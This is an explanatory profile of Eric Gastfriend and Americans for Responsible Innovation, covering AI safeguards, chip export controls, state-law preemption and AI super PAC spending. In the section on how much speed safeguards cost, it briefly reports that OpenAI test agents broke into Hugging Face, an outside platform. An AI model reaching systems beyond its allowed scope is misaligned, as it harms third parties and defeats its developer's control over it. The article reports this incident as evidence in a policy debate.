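# Eric Gastfriend's public statements on AI risk and AI policy

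## Who Eric Gastfriend is and where the statements come from

Eric Gastfriend is an American technology entrepreneur and the executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that lobbies for safeguards on artificial intelligence. He and Brad Carson, a former congressman and ARI's president, founded the organisation in late 2023 and launched it publicly in March 2024. Before ARI, Gastfriend was known publicly mainly for a company that pays people to stay sober and one widely read paper about the number of scientists in the world.

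### From cloud gaming to addiction treatment

Gastfriend graduated from Brown University in 2010 with a degree in international relations and earned an MBA from Harvard Business School in 2015. In between, he spent three years as general manager of Happy Cloud, a cloud gaming startup. According to Vator's *Eric Gastfriend*, a profile on a website for startup founders, he oversaw software development there and licensed the company's technology to large game publishers such as Warner Bros. In the profile's questionnaire, he said he loved technology and coding but hated debugging, so the business side suited him better.

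A family member's struggle with addiction led to Gastfriend's next company. His father David, an addiction psychiatrist, knew of effective treatments that hardly anyone was using. One of them, contingency management, gives patients small payments when they prove they have stayed off a drug. Its cost and the difficulty of monitoring patients had limited its use. According to The Boston Globe's *A Little Reward for Sobriety Makes a Big Impact*, Gastfriend told his father that smartphone apps, connected testing devices and telehealth could remove those obstacles. The two founded DynamiCare Health in 2016, with Eric as chief executive and David as chief medical officer, and raised about $6 million from investors.

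DynamiCare members use a Bluetooth breathalyzer or take saliva tests, and the app confirms through the phone's GPS that they attend appointments. It pays them up to $100 a month for good results, and a recovery coach checks in by text and video. The evidence for the product is favourable but incomplete. *Use of Digital Health and Digital Therapeutics to Treat SUD*, a scholarly review of treatments for substance use disorder (SUD), reports that adults with alcohol use disorder stayed sober more successfully when they added DynamiCare to their usual care. It also notes a trial that ended in 2019 and had published no results. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the product its Breakthrough Device designation for treating smoking during pregnancy, which speeds up review but is not approval. According to DynamiCare Health (2021), by the end of 2021 the company had also received four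 grants from the National Institutes of Health and won the $1 million Ohio Opioid Technology Challenge.

Gastfriend left his post as chief executive of DynamiCare Health around the time ARI began. The company's *Our Leadership* lists Kelley Bowker as chief executive since 2023. Gastfriend still sits on the company's board, according to his official biography, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Eric Gastfriend*.

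### The Future of Life Institute and the paper on scientists

Gastfriend had a link to the study of catastrophic risk years before ARI. For AI, catastrophic risk means the chance that the technology causes harm on the scale of mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from such harms. Its author page, *Eric Gastfriend*, describes him as an MBA student in the class of 2015 and mentions no post at the institute. The only link that can be documented is a paper that the institute introduces as "written and submitted" by Gastfriend, the usual wording for an outside contributor. The paper cites web pages he consulted in September 2015, so it dates from that autumn or soon after.

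Gastfriend's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* takes its title from a claim by Derek de Solla Price, who founded the statistical study of science. Price wrote in 1961 that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were then alive, but he believed that the growth behind this figure was already levelling off. The physicist David Goodstein argued in 1994, mostly from US data, that the slowdown had arrived. Gastfriend used three measures to check both the statistic and the trend against newer figures.

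| Measure | Where the figures come from | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| PhDs granted per year | Education ministries of the US, UK, Australia, India and China | About 18 years since 1961 |
| Patents granted per year | The World Intellectual Property Organization and national patent offices | About 19 years since 1961 |
| Papers published per year | An analysis by Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz | 9 years in the second half of the 20th century |

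In the PhD figures, American growth flattens after 1971, and China makes up the difference from the 1980s. The patent curve has dips that Gastfriend ties to events such as the two world wars and the end of the Soviet Union, but the long-term trend stays exponential. The PhD data are the weakest part. For most countries other than the US, they began only in 1999, so Gastfriend drew a straight line back to the year of each country's first PhD. He argued that this mattered little because those countries still granted few PhDs in 1999 compared with the US. Germany, France, Japan and the Soviet Union are missing, and Gastfriend does not say whether the count leaves out doctorates in subjects such as history.

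To get from growth to the share of scientists alive takes one more step, and a simple model makes it visible. Suppose the number of people who enter science each year doubles every T years, and has done so for a long time. Then the running total of all scientists who ever lived also doubles every T years. Suppose further that each scientist lives L years after entering. Everyone who entered more than L years ago is dead, and those people made up the whole running total as it stood L years ago, which is a fraction 2^(−L/T) of today's. The share alive is therefore

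1 − 2^(−L/T).

If a scientific lifetime is 50 years and the total number of scientists who have ever lived doubles every 15 years, that total has doubled 3.3 times within one scientific lifetime, so about 90% of all scientists are alive today.

Gastfriend assumed that a scientist receives a PhD at 27 and dies at 80, so L is 53. His data run to 2012, so on this assumption everyone who graduated in 1959 or later is alive and everyone who graduated earlier is dead, which makes the share alive exactly 90%. The formula with L = 53 and his doubling time of 18 years gives 87%. This is lower partly because growth before 1961 was faster, with a doubling about every 15 years by Price's estimate, so the older generations were smaller than an 18-year doubling implies. Gastfriend also left out scientists from before 1900. With both changes, the model gives 90%. Including the scientists from before 1900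 lowers that to 89%, so he was right to guess that they hardly matter.

The statistic is also more reliable than the data behind it. If the doubling time were 30 years instead of 18, 71% of all scientists who have ever lived would still be alive. The headline figure is therefore hard to overturn, but it is also a poor way to distinguish fast growth from very fast growth.

Gastfriend also considered two objections to the idea that more scientists produce proportionally more science. One is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, perhaps faster than the number of scientists grows. He agreed that discoveries get harder for the individual scientist, but replied that science builds on itself, so many more people can use even a small advance. This mechanism is plausible, but he offered no measurement of it, and the three data series can't provide one because none of them measures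 how much a discovery is worth.

The other objection is that standards have fallen. Gastfriend did a rough calculation, assuming that two thirds of published findings could be replicated in 1900 and only one third can be now. If output doubled seven times over the century, halving the share that can be replicated cancels one doubling and leaves six. The figure of seven assumes that the number of papers doubled every 15 years, although the paper earlier gave a doubling time of 9 years for the second half of the century. This slip doesn't weaken the argument, because faster growth would mean more doublings.

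Gastfriend concluded that science was still growing exponentially and that a "blistering pace of innovation" lay ahead. He did not discuss danger from AI in the paper, and he mentioned machine learning only once, as an example of a field that draws on statistics and faster computers and then helps other sciences. He came closest to discussing risk near the end, where he wrote that the growth of science has far-reaching implications "both good and bad" for humanity's future, without naming any. The paper shows that he was interested in the speed of technological change and chose to publish with an institute concerned with extreme risks, but it is not evidence of what he thought about AI in 2015.

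Reddit users picked up the paper in April 2017, and it quickly became the most read article on the Future of Life Institute's site, according to the institute's *FLI April, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

### What ARI does

Carson brought the government experience to ARI, having been a congressman, Under Secretary of the Army and Acting Under Secretary of Defense. He had also been president of the University of Tulsa. In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) introduced themselves as a former member of Congress and a health technology founder, and divided the group's work into current harms, national security and emerging risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team* lists 34 staff besides the two founders, many of them from congressional offices and federal agencies. The seven outside advisers include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Scott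 Aaronson and a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, Stewart Baker. The leadership team takes responsibility for ARI's positions, and the advisers have no say over them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* that its mission is to help US policymakers govern fast-moving technologies in a way that protects the public and leaves room for innovation. It lobbies Congress, writes to agencies and publishes analyses of bills. In April 2026, ARI asked the White House to stop exports of advanced AI chips to China, as Defense One (2026) reported. Government limits on what companies may sell abroad are called export controls. In September 2026, ARI announced new staff to work with lawmakers in all 50 states, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

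ARI usually calls what it wants "guardrails," meaning legal or technical safeguards on how companies and others build, test, release or use AI. Examples include a law that requires developers to publish their safety tests and a filter that keeps a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. ARI uses "emerging risks" for threats that have only begun to appear and may grow unpredictably as AI improves. These threats need not be large enough to be called catastrophic.

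Much of the fight over AI guardrails in the US is about who may set them. A federal law or policy preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same subject. Congress can replace state rules with a national standard, or it can block them and put nothing in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) feared the second outcome in June 2025, when a proposed federal moratorium would have halted state regulation of AI. ARI (2025) reviewed existing state laws in five areas, including children's online safety and the government's own use of AI, and estimated how likely the moratorium was to void each one. It concluded that the broad wording could void a wide range of them. ARI opposed the bill, and no court had interpreted it, but the group's distinction between replacing state rules and only removing them is a real one.

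The issue came back in June 2026 with a preemption bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and allied groups gathered thousands of petitions against preemption from Massachusetts voters, and ARI bought advertisements in the state.

Petitions and advertisements about a bill are ordinary work for a policy nonprofit. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit defined in the US tax code. It may lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as electoral politics is not its main activity. US law does not generally require it to name its donors publicly, although it names some of them.

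A political action committee, or PAC, exists to influence elections. An ordinary PAC may give money directly to candidates, but the law caps both its donations to them and the donations it receives, which can be at most $5,000 a year from any one person. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from companies, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Both kinds must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. One super PAC network, Leading the Future, backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

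### The statements since 2024

Gastfriend's known public statements on AI are few and short. His name appears in five ARI texts from 2024 and 2025, but one of them contains no words that can be credited to him.

- March 6, 2024: the letter that announced ARI's launch, which Gastfriend co-signed with Carson.
- May 8, 2024: a press release about a new hire, Gastfriend (2024), in *Former OMB Senior Official Joins New AI Policy Advocacy Organization*. ARI's website gives Gastfriend as the author, but the people it quotes are Carson and the new hire, Satya Thallam.
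- May 15, 2024: a signed statement on the AI roadmap of a bipartisan group of senators, Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*. This one is in Gastfriend's name alone.
- March 2025: a press quote on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, in a release by ARI's head of communications, Chris MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda*. The release accompanied a longer comment to the White House, which is ARI's text and does not count as Gastfriend's own words.
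- April 2025: a press quote on new US limits on sales of the H20, an Nvidia chip that Chinese firms had ordered in bulk, in MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*.

These are all press statements, not interviews or op-eds. Organisations write press statements to put a position on record, and often several people help write them. They are good evidence of what Gastfriend was willing to support publicly, but readers can infer little from them about how he reasons in private.

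Carson speaks for ARI more often than Gastfriend does. He did so in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he wrote an op-ed criticising the White House's AI framework, and ARI promoted the op-ed in Rocco's *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids*. The two founders do not seem to divide the work by subject. When ARI asked the Commerce Department in April 2025 to restrict exports of the H20 chip, MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports* quoted Carson. The department did so days later, and ARI's release quoted Gastfriend.

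## Why Gastfriend wants AI safeguards, and the objection about China

Gastfriend argues that the government should adopt AI safeguards before harms grow into crises, and that it can do so without holding back American companies. He has made this argument only in parts, spread across short public statements. The most serious objection is that safeguards would slow American firms and let China overtake them.

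### The case for acting early

In the March 2024 launch letter, Carson and Gastfriend began with the risks in "the dual-use nature of AI." A technology is dual-use when the same capability can be used for good or harm. A model that helps a chemist plan a synthesis, for instance, may also help someone make a poison. The founders wanted to prevent "the proliferation of dangerous capabilities," a phrase that echoes arms control. The worry is that many people could gain these capabilities, no matter who developed them first.

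The letter covers three areas of work: current harms, including algorithmic bias and interference in elections; national security, including export controls and national competitiveness; and emerging risks. The founders defined emerging risks but gave no examples, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. By putting competitiveness under national security, they treated America's lead over its rivals as something AI policy should protect. They also wrote that policy could achieve its aims "without stifling the innovation that drives progress," but gave no reason to think so.

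In a short post, *ARI's launch featured in Axios*, Gastfriend quoted Axios's description of an ARI proposal for an AI Auditing Oversight Board. The proposed board is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. It would presumably work the same way, with outside auditors examining developers' systems and the board checking that the auditors did their job honestly.

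Two months after the launch, in a statement on the Senate's AI roadmap, Gastfriend urged Congress to turn the roadmap into legislation because AI capabilities were advancing rapidly. He also supported full funding for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ARI had co-led a letter on that subject, which had more than 90 signatories. He wrote that "the cost of inaction is too high" and that the window for US leadership on global AI policy was shrinking.

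By March 2025, while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, Gastfriend was appealing more directly to national strength. He said in MacKenzie's press release that for America to lead on AI, the White House had to deal with national security, international competitiveness and workforce risks "before any of these issues turns into a crisis." He warned that a hands-off approach could repeat the mistakes of social media policy, where inaction had fuelled problems "from privacy abuses to youth harms." He did not mention algorithmic bias or electoral interference, both of which were in the launch letter.

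Gastfriend did not say in any of these texts how likely an AI catastrophe is or how bad it could be, and the word "catastrophic" does not appear in them. No later op-ed or interview of his on the subject is known. Others in the debate do give numbers. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance that AI kills people on a vast scale above 10 percent, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). Gastfriend has endorsed no such figure, and his work for ARI does not imply one.

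Together the statements amount to the following argument, although Gastfriend has never laid it out this way:

1. AI capabilities are advancing quickly, and the same capabilities can serve good and harmful ends.
2. Some of the harms are already here, and others may grow in ways that are hard to predict.
3. Lawmakers who wait for a crisis act too late, as they did with social media.
4. Safeguards can protect the public without stifling innovation.
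5. Therefore the US should put safeguards in place now.

The conclusion depends as much on the claim about innovation as on the claim about waiting. If safeguards greatly slowed innovation, waiting might be the better choice even if it led to some harm.

### The comparison with social media

Social media is the only historical evidence Gastfriend offered for acting early. Carson has used it too. In an Americans for Responsible Innovation release on the proposal to block state AI laws, he said that lawmakers had "stalled on social media safeguards for a decade" and that AI was moving fast. The point about speed is Carson's, and it strengthens the comparison because if lawmakers were too slow to keep up with social media, they will fall further behind a faster technology.

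A recent court case supports Gastfriend's point about young people. In K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, a 20-year-old woman alleged that features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay had addicted her to Instagram and YouTube, which she had used since childhood. Meta and Google were found negligent, according to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* (2026). The remedy came years after the harm began, as Gastfriend's argument would predict. But it came through existing negligence law, so opponents of new AI rules can cite the same case as evidence that courts can deal with technology companies without a new statute.

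Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2025, he called the light regulation of the internet since the 1990s one of the greatest policy successes of our lifetimes. He cited government figures that put the US digital economy at more than $4 trillion in gross output and 8.9 million jobs in 2022. These figures cover the whole digital economy and don't measure what a privacy law or a rule on addictive design would have cost. Most of that output might have existed even with those rules. Gastfriend didn't estimate their cost either.

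The comparison with social media is weakest for catastrophic risk. The harms of social media built up in public over years, and lawmakers could have responded as complaints and research appeared. The first clear case of an AI catastrophe might be the event a rule was meant to prevent. That is a stronger reason not to wait, but it also means that the history of social media can't show that the danger is real. Someone who doubts that AI could cause mass casualties can accept everything Gastfriend said about privacy and young people and still see no need for rules against catastrophe.

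Lawsuits also deter everyday harms better than catastrophes. A court can order a company to compensate an injured user, which gives other companies a reason to be careful. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit deters too little. The social media comparison therefore supports rules against everyday harms fairly well, but for catastrophic risk it supports only the claim that Congress tends to be slow.

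Acting early can also go wrong. Thierer pointed to Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis signed a major AI law in 2024 and a year later wanted a special legislative session to fix it. Polis had warned that the law would create a complex compliance regime for everyone who develops or deploys AI. One troubled law doesn't discredit early action in general, but it is a kind of problem that the social media example doesn't show.

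### The objection that regulation helps China

Thierer's main argument in the testimony was about competition. He said that American AI firms risked being squeezed between European regulation and state laws, with more than 1,000 AI-related bills already introduced less than five months into 2025. A founder working in a dorm room or garage might face hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. He argued that this would reduce innovation at home and weaken America's position against China. He thought existing law on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products already covered many AI harms.

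His remedy was a federal "learning period" moratorium on state AI rules. He cited two precedents, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. The 1998 act is an awkward example of a learning period because Congress made it permanent in 2016.

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, put the objection more bluntly in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), writing that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century." He added that no amount of regulation would stop AI development. The argument is that American rules bind American firms while Chinese firms keep going, and the country with the leading technology sets the terms on which everyone else uses it. Gastfriend also wants the US to shape global AI policy, but he expects it to do so by legislating early.

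Thierer and Liccardo were each criticising something somewhat different from what Gastfriend proposes. Thierer objected to a patchwork of state laws, but accepted that Congress could add regulations as part of a national framework. His dorm-room founder is also unlikely to be training the most advanced models, which takes enormous computing power, so a rule limited to the largest developers would mostly not affect such founders. Liccardo was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt the construction of data centres. He wanted faster permits for data centres and tax credits for job training, and he concluded that policymakers should take hold of the steering wheel rather than brake or accelerate, a position Gastfriend could also endorse.

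The R Street Institute has since applied the objection to other proposals. Mark Dalton's *Model Panic* (2026) argued that fear of open-source AI was ceding ground to China. This could matter for ARI's aim of stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading, since a developer can't take back a model that anyone may download. In September 2026, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* criticised a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and said it envisioned comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation. Gastfriend's known statements don't call for a ban on open models or superintelligence, so these criticisms apply to him only in part. The basic worry that any binding rule would burden American firms but not their Chinese rivals still applies.

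### Export controls as an answer

ARI replies that the US can protect its lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. Most of the detailed argument comes from ARI or Carson. Gastfriend's only known contributions are the launch letter, which listed export controls among ARI's concerns, and his press quote on the April 2025 H20 restrictions.

Carson signed the letter that had asked for those restrictions. In it, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) told the Commerce Department that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies had ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s, more than a million chips. Nvidia's H20 has high-bandwidth memory, which makes it good at inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. During inference, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so fast memory often matters more than calculating speed.

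Inference also helps to build new models. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt a task many times, and training then favours the successful attempts. Developers also use models to write synthetic training data. ARI therefore argued that the H20 could speed up frontier development in China even though it was weaker than Nvidia's best chips in other respects. In its letter, ARI asked the department to clarify that controls covered the H20, bring them in before Nvidia could fill the rush orders, and give companies a clear timetable. ARI added that the controls would give the US leverage in its trade dispute with China, which had just restricted exports of rare earths.

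In MacKenzie's release about the letter, Carson called access to advanced chips the bottleneck in China's AI development. He returned to the idea in an October 2025 interview. In promoting the interview on Bluesky, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) summarized the argument that AI needs computing power, data and energy, and that China leads in data and energy while the US dominates in computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a similar case and treats the limits of Huawei, China's main chip designer, as evidence that the controls work.

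That same month, ARI sent the Trump administration a memo opposing the sale to China of Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. The immediate issue was the B30A, a weakened Blackwell that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. ARI said that such sales "would trade away America's technological edge." It also publicised research by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that exporting the B30A could shrink a 31-fold American lead in computing power to less than fourfold, or even reverse it. Elsewhere, the institute estimated the existing American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at fivefold. The two figures evidently measure different things, and ARI's post did not explain the larger one, so the size of the projected effect is harder to trust than its direction.

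The White House later decided to block the B30A, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*, which relied on a report in The Information. There is no evidence that ARI's memo caused the decision. The policy then loosened in December, when President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China (Fortune, 2025). Blackwell chips were still excluded. The Commerce Department made this a formal rule on January 13, 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The institute also pointed out that the government had never settled what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success.

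Critics say the controls defeat their own purpose. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argued that they had sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency and strengthened competing AI ecosystems. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recommends letting US companies sell into the Chinese market. On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to buy from Huawei and so fund its growth.

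A Chinese ban announced in September 2025 counts against that view. China's internet regulator said it would bar the country's largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip, having already warned them against buying the H20. Beijing was evidently willing to give up American chips it could have had, so offering more may not slow its push for independence. However, earlier US controls may have helped start that push. MacKenzie concluded in *China bans tech companies from buying Nvidia AI chips* that US policy should prioritize sales to American developers and allies.

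ARI supported the GAIN AI Act, which would do some of this by making chipmakers serve US buyers before exporting to countries such as China. According to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the paperwork could also delay deliveries to American customers, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, saw no shortage of chips. ARI's answer to the China objection would therefore also regulate American companies, with some of the costs that Thierer warned about.

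Export controls would help Gastfriend's case by lengthening the American lead, which leaves more time for safeguards. But they don't show that safeguards impose little burden, and they don't address the fear that only one side will follow rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) responded to that fear separately, in a news item applauding reports that the US and China would begin talks on AI safety. The same news list includes ARI's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, about a bill against chip smuggling.

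### How much speed safeguards cost

The main question is whether safeguards would slow American firms enough to matter, which depends partly on how far ahead they are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. On Epoch's capability index, that gap was about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

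The gap between open and closed models is a fair guide to the gap with China, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models*, a reader calculated that one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, trailed three comparable closed models by five months and two others, Grok 4 and GPT-5-Pro, by eight to nine months. The gap therefore depends on which closed models are counted as its equals. These comparisons exclude Chinese models with unpublished weights, which could be closer to the American ones.

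The kind of delay matters as much as the size of the lead. Suppose that an outside audit holds up every new American model by one month. A four-month lead then shrinks to three months and stays there. A rule that slows research itself does more damage, because the loss keeps growing. If American progress slows by a fraction s while Chinese progress continues as before, a lead of G months disappears after

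G / s months.

If American labs were four months ahead, a 5% slowdown would erase their lead in 80 months, and a 25% slowdown would erase it in 16. If they were nine months ahead, it would take 180 and 36 months. The calculation assumes that a slowdown in American labs would not slow Chinese labs. To the extent that Chinese labs learn from American models, the lead would last longer.

Most of what Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks for seems likely to cause only short delays. In an ARI statement on a bill to fund American AI research and infrastructure, Carson said that a national framework should start with mandatory testing. He also welcomed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill that would require developers to have safety frameworks and would set up independent assessment of them. But in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he questioned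 whether developers should decide for themselves to release a model that poses a serious threat. If someone else made that decision, one refusal could hold a model back for longer than the four-month lead. Gastfriend, Thierer and Liccardo have not estimated how many months of delay any particular safeguard would cause.

Going without safeguards also has risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before Congress had passed any binding safety rules for such systems. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, and an audit might not have prevented it. It is still better evidence for Gastfriend's argument than social media, because the harm came from AI systems acting in ways their developer had not intended. The objection about China is weak against a rule that makes developers prove their test agents can't reach outside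 systems, because the rule would be narrow and developers would bear most of the cost only once. The objection is much stronger against a rule that lets an outside body keep a finished model off the market for months.

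## The election fight with Leading the Future

Gastfriend has made no known public statement about Leading the Future, the super PAC network that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025. Carson has spoken about it often, partly because he also co-leads a rival group, Public First Action. Gastfriend's connection to the subject is indirect. He and Carson wrote in the March 2024 launch letter that ARI takes no industry money, and in June 2026 he signed a financial report for ARI PAC, the small political action committee registered under ARI's name.

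### What Leading the Future wants

Leading the Future's largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to federal filings consulted for Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported that other early backers included the investor Joe Lonsdale's firm and the AI search company Perplexity.

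Republican consultant Zac Moffatt and Democratic consultant Josh Vlasto lead the network. Moffatt's firm has worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress, and Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer. In the launch release, published in Albany CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), they described their cause as "economic growth, national security, and global leadership." The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission.

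Leading the Future says it supports sensible guardrails, but it wants Congress to set them. Like Thierer, the industry argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow development and help China. The network therefore backs candidates who support a "responsible national framework" and opposes those who undermine it, according to The Next Web (2026). On this view, a state legislator who writes even a reasonable AI law adds to the problem.

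Its advertisements don't always make that case to voters. In Texas, one of its affiliates spent $372,000 supporting the congressional candidate Chris Gober with an ad that did not mention AI, Texas Tribune (2026) reported. If such a candidate wins, the result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI regulation.

Published totals for the network's money differ widely because they count different things. The table uses the launch figure from Fortune (2025), the figure the network announced, reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), an NPR count carried by WYSU (2026), and the closing balance from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

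| Date | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | Money committed at the launch |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | Money raised by the network and affiliated groups, by its own account |
| June 2026 | More than $75 million | Money raised, in NPR's count |
| June 2026 | $23.5 million | Money spent, in NPR's count |
| November 2026 | Just over $20 million | Money left after the election |

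The $140 million covers affiliated groups as well as the super PAC. One of them, Build American AI, runs issue ads for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Money given directly to an advocacy group doesn't have to appear in a super PAC's filings, and the announced total may also include unpaid pledges.

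Adding Leading the Future's receipts to those of its affiliates would double-count the money it transferred to them. It sent $13 million to affiliated groups in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, it moved $20 million to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Some of the spending is also hard to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept's analysis of federal records, found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

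### The dispute over preemption

Leading the Future and Public First Action both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They disagree most about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Gastfriend has not addressed this question in any known statement, so ARI's position here comes from Carson and the organisation itself.

Part of the case for preemption is practical and doesn't depend on the China argument. An AI company usually offers the same model in every state, so one state's rule can shape the product everywhere. A single federal law would prevent that.

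Opponents fear that Congress will remove state protections without replacing them, as ARI did during the 2025 moratorium fight. Congress again considered blocking state AI laws, this time in the annual defence bill. In December 2025, the Trump administration promised that preemption would still protect children, creators and communities, and released its framework the following March. In his 2026 op-ed, Carson argued that the framework broke this promise while freezing the work of state legislators. He called it "an abdication of responsibility," Rocco reported for ARI. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, made a similar argument and joined a coalition asking members of Congress to disavow support from AI super PACs.

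Carson is open to federal rules and has said a national framework should start with mandatory testing. He disagrees with the industry about what a federal law must contain before it may override state laws. State laws give AI companies a reason to want a federal law, and Congress can use that to bargain for stronger safeguards. If Congress blocks the state laws first, the companies have much less reason to accept those safeguards.

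For the same reason, delay in Congress can hurt the industry as well as help it. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, an article on the New York primary, that a slow-moving Congress favours Leading the Future. That is true of federal safeguards, but if Congress passes nothing, the states remain free to legislate. ARI has prepared for that outcome. Its state programme has a dozen new staff and is meant to answer "a wave of industry-backed proposals" in the legislatures, according to Rocco in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*.

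The dispute also divides Republicans. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he won his June race for the state Senate after months of attacking AI super PAC money. After the November election, the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) described two possible majorities in Congress. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite to constrain AI companies, or pragmatists from both parties could unite to speed up adoption. Preemption would probably mean something quite different under each majority.

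### ARI PAC and Public First Action

ARI, ARI PAC and Public First Action are separate bodies. ARI PAC is an ordinary PAC that gives money directly to candidates, within legal limits. Public First Action is a nonprofit with three allied PACs, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The Democratic PAC is called Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican one is called Defending Our Values. Gastfriend has no known post at Public First Action.

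As treasurer, Gastfriend signed ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers May 14 to June 3, and certified that it was true and complete to the best of his knowledge. His signature doesn't show whether he chose the candidates who received money.

Four people gave ARI PAC $5,000 each in those three weeks. They were a member of technical staff at Anthropic, another at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, a research scientist at Adobe, and a self-employed trader. The trader's donations for the year had reached $10,000, twice the legal limit, and ARI PAC was already processing a refund.

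ARI PAC gave away the same total, $20,000, to 12 committees. The largest gift was $5,000 to ALSOPAC, a Maryland committee. Representatives Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, each received $2,500 through their committees, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska received $2,000. The other eight gifts were $1,000 each, including those to Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat. Washington lobbies commonly make small gifts to sitting members of both parties to build relationships, but such gifts do little to counter a super PAC.

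By early June, ARI PAC had taken in $163,343 since January and paid out $109,277, none of it on independent advertising for or against candidates. Super PACs on the pro-safeguards side spent about 400 times that $109,277 by the election. Gastfriend's documented financial part in the election fight is therefore very small.

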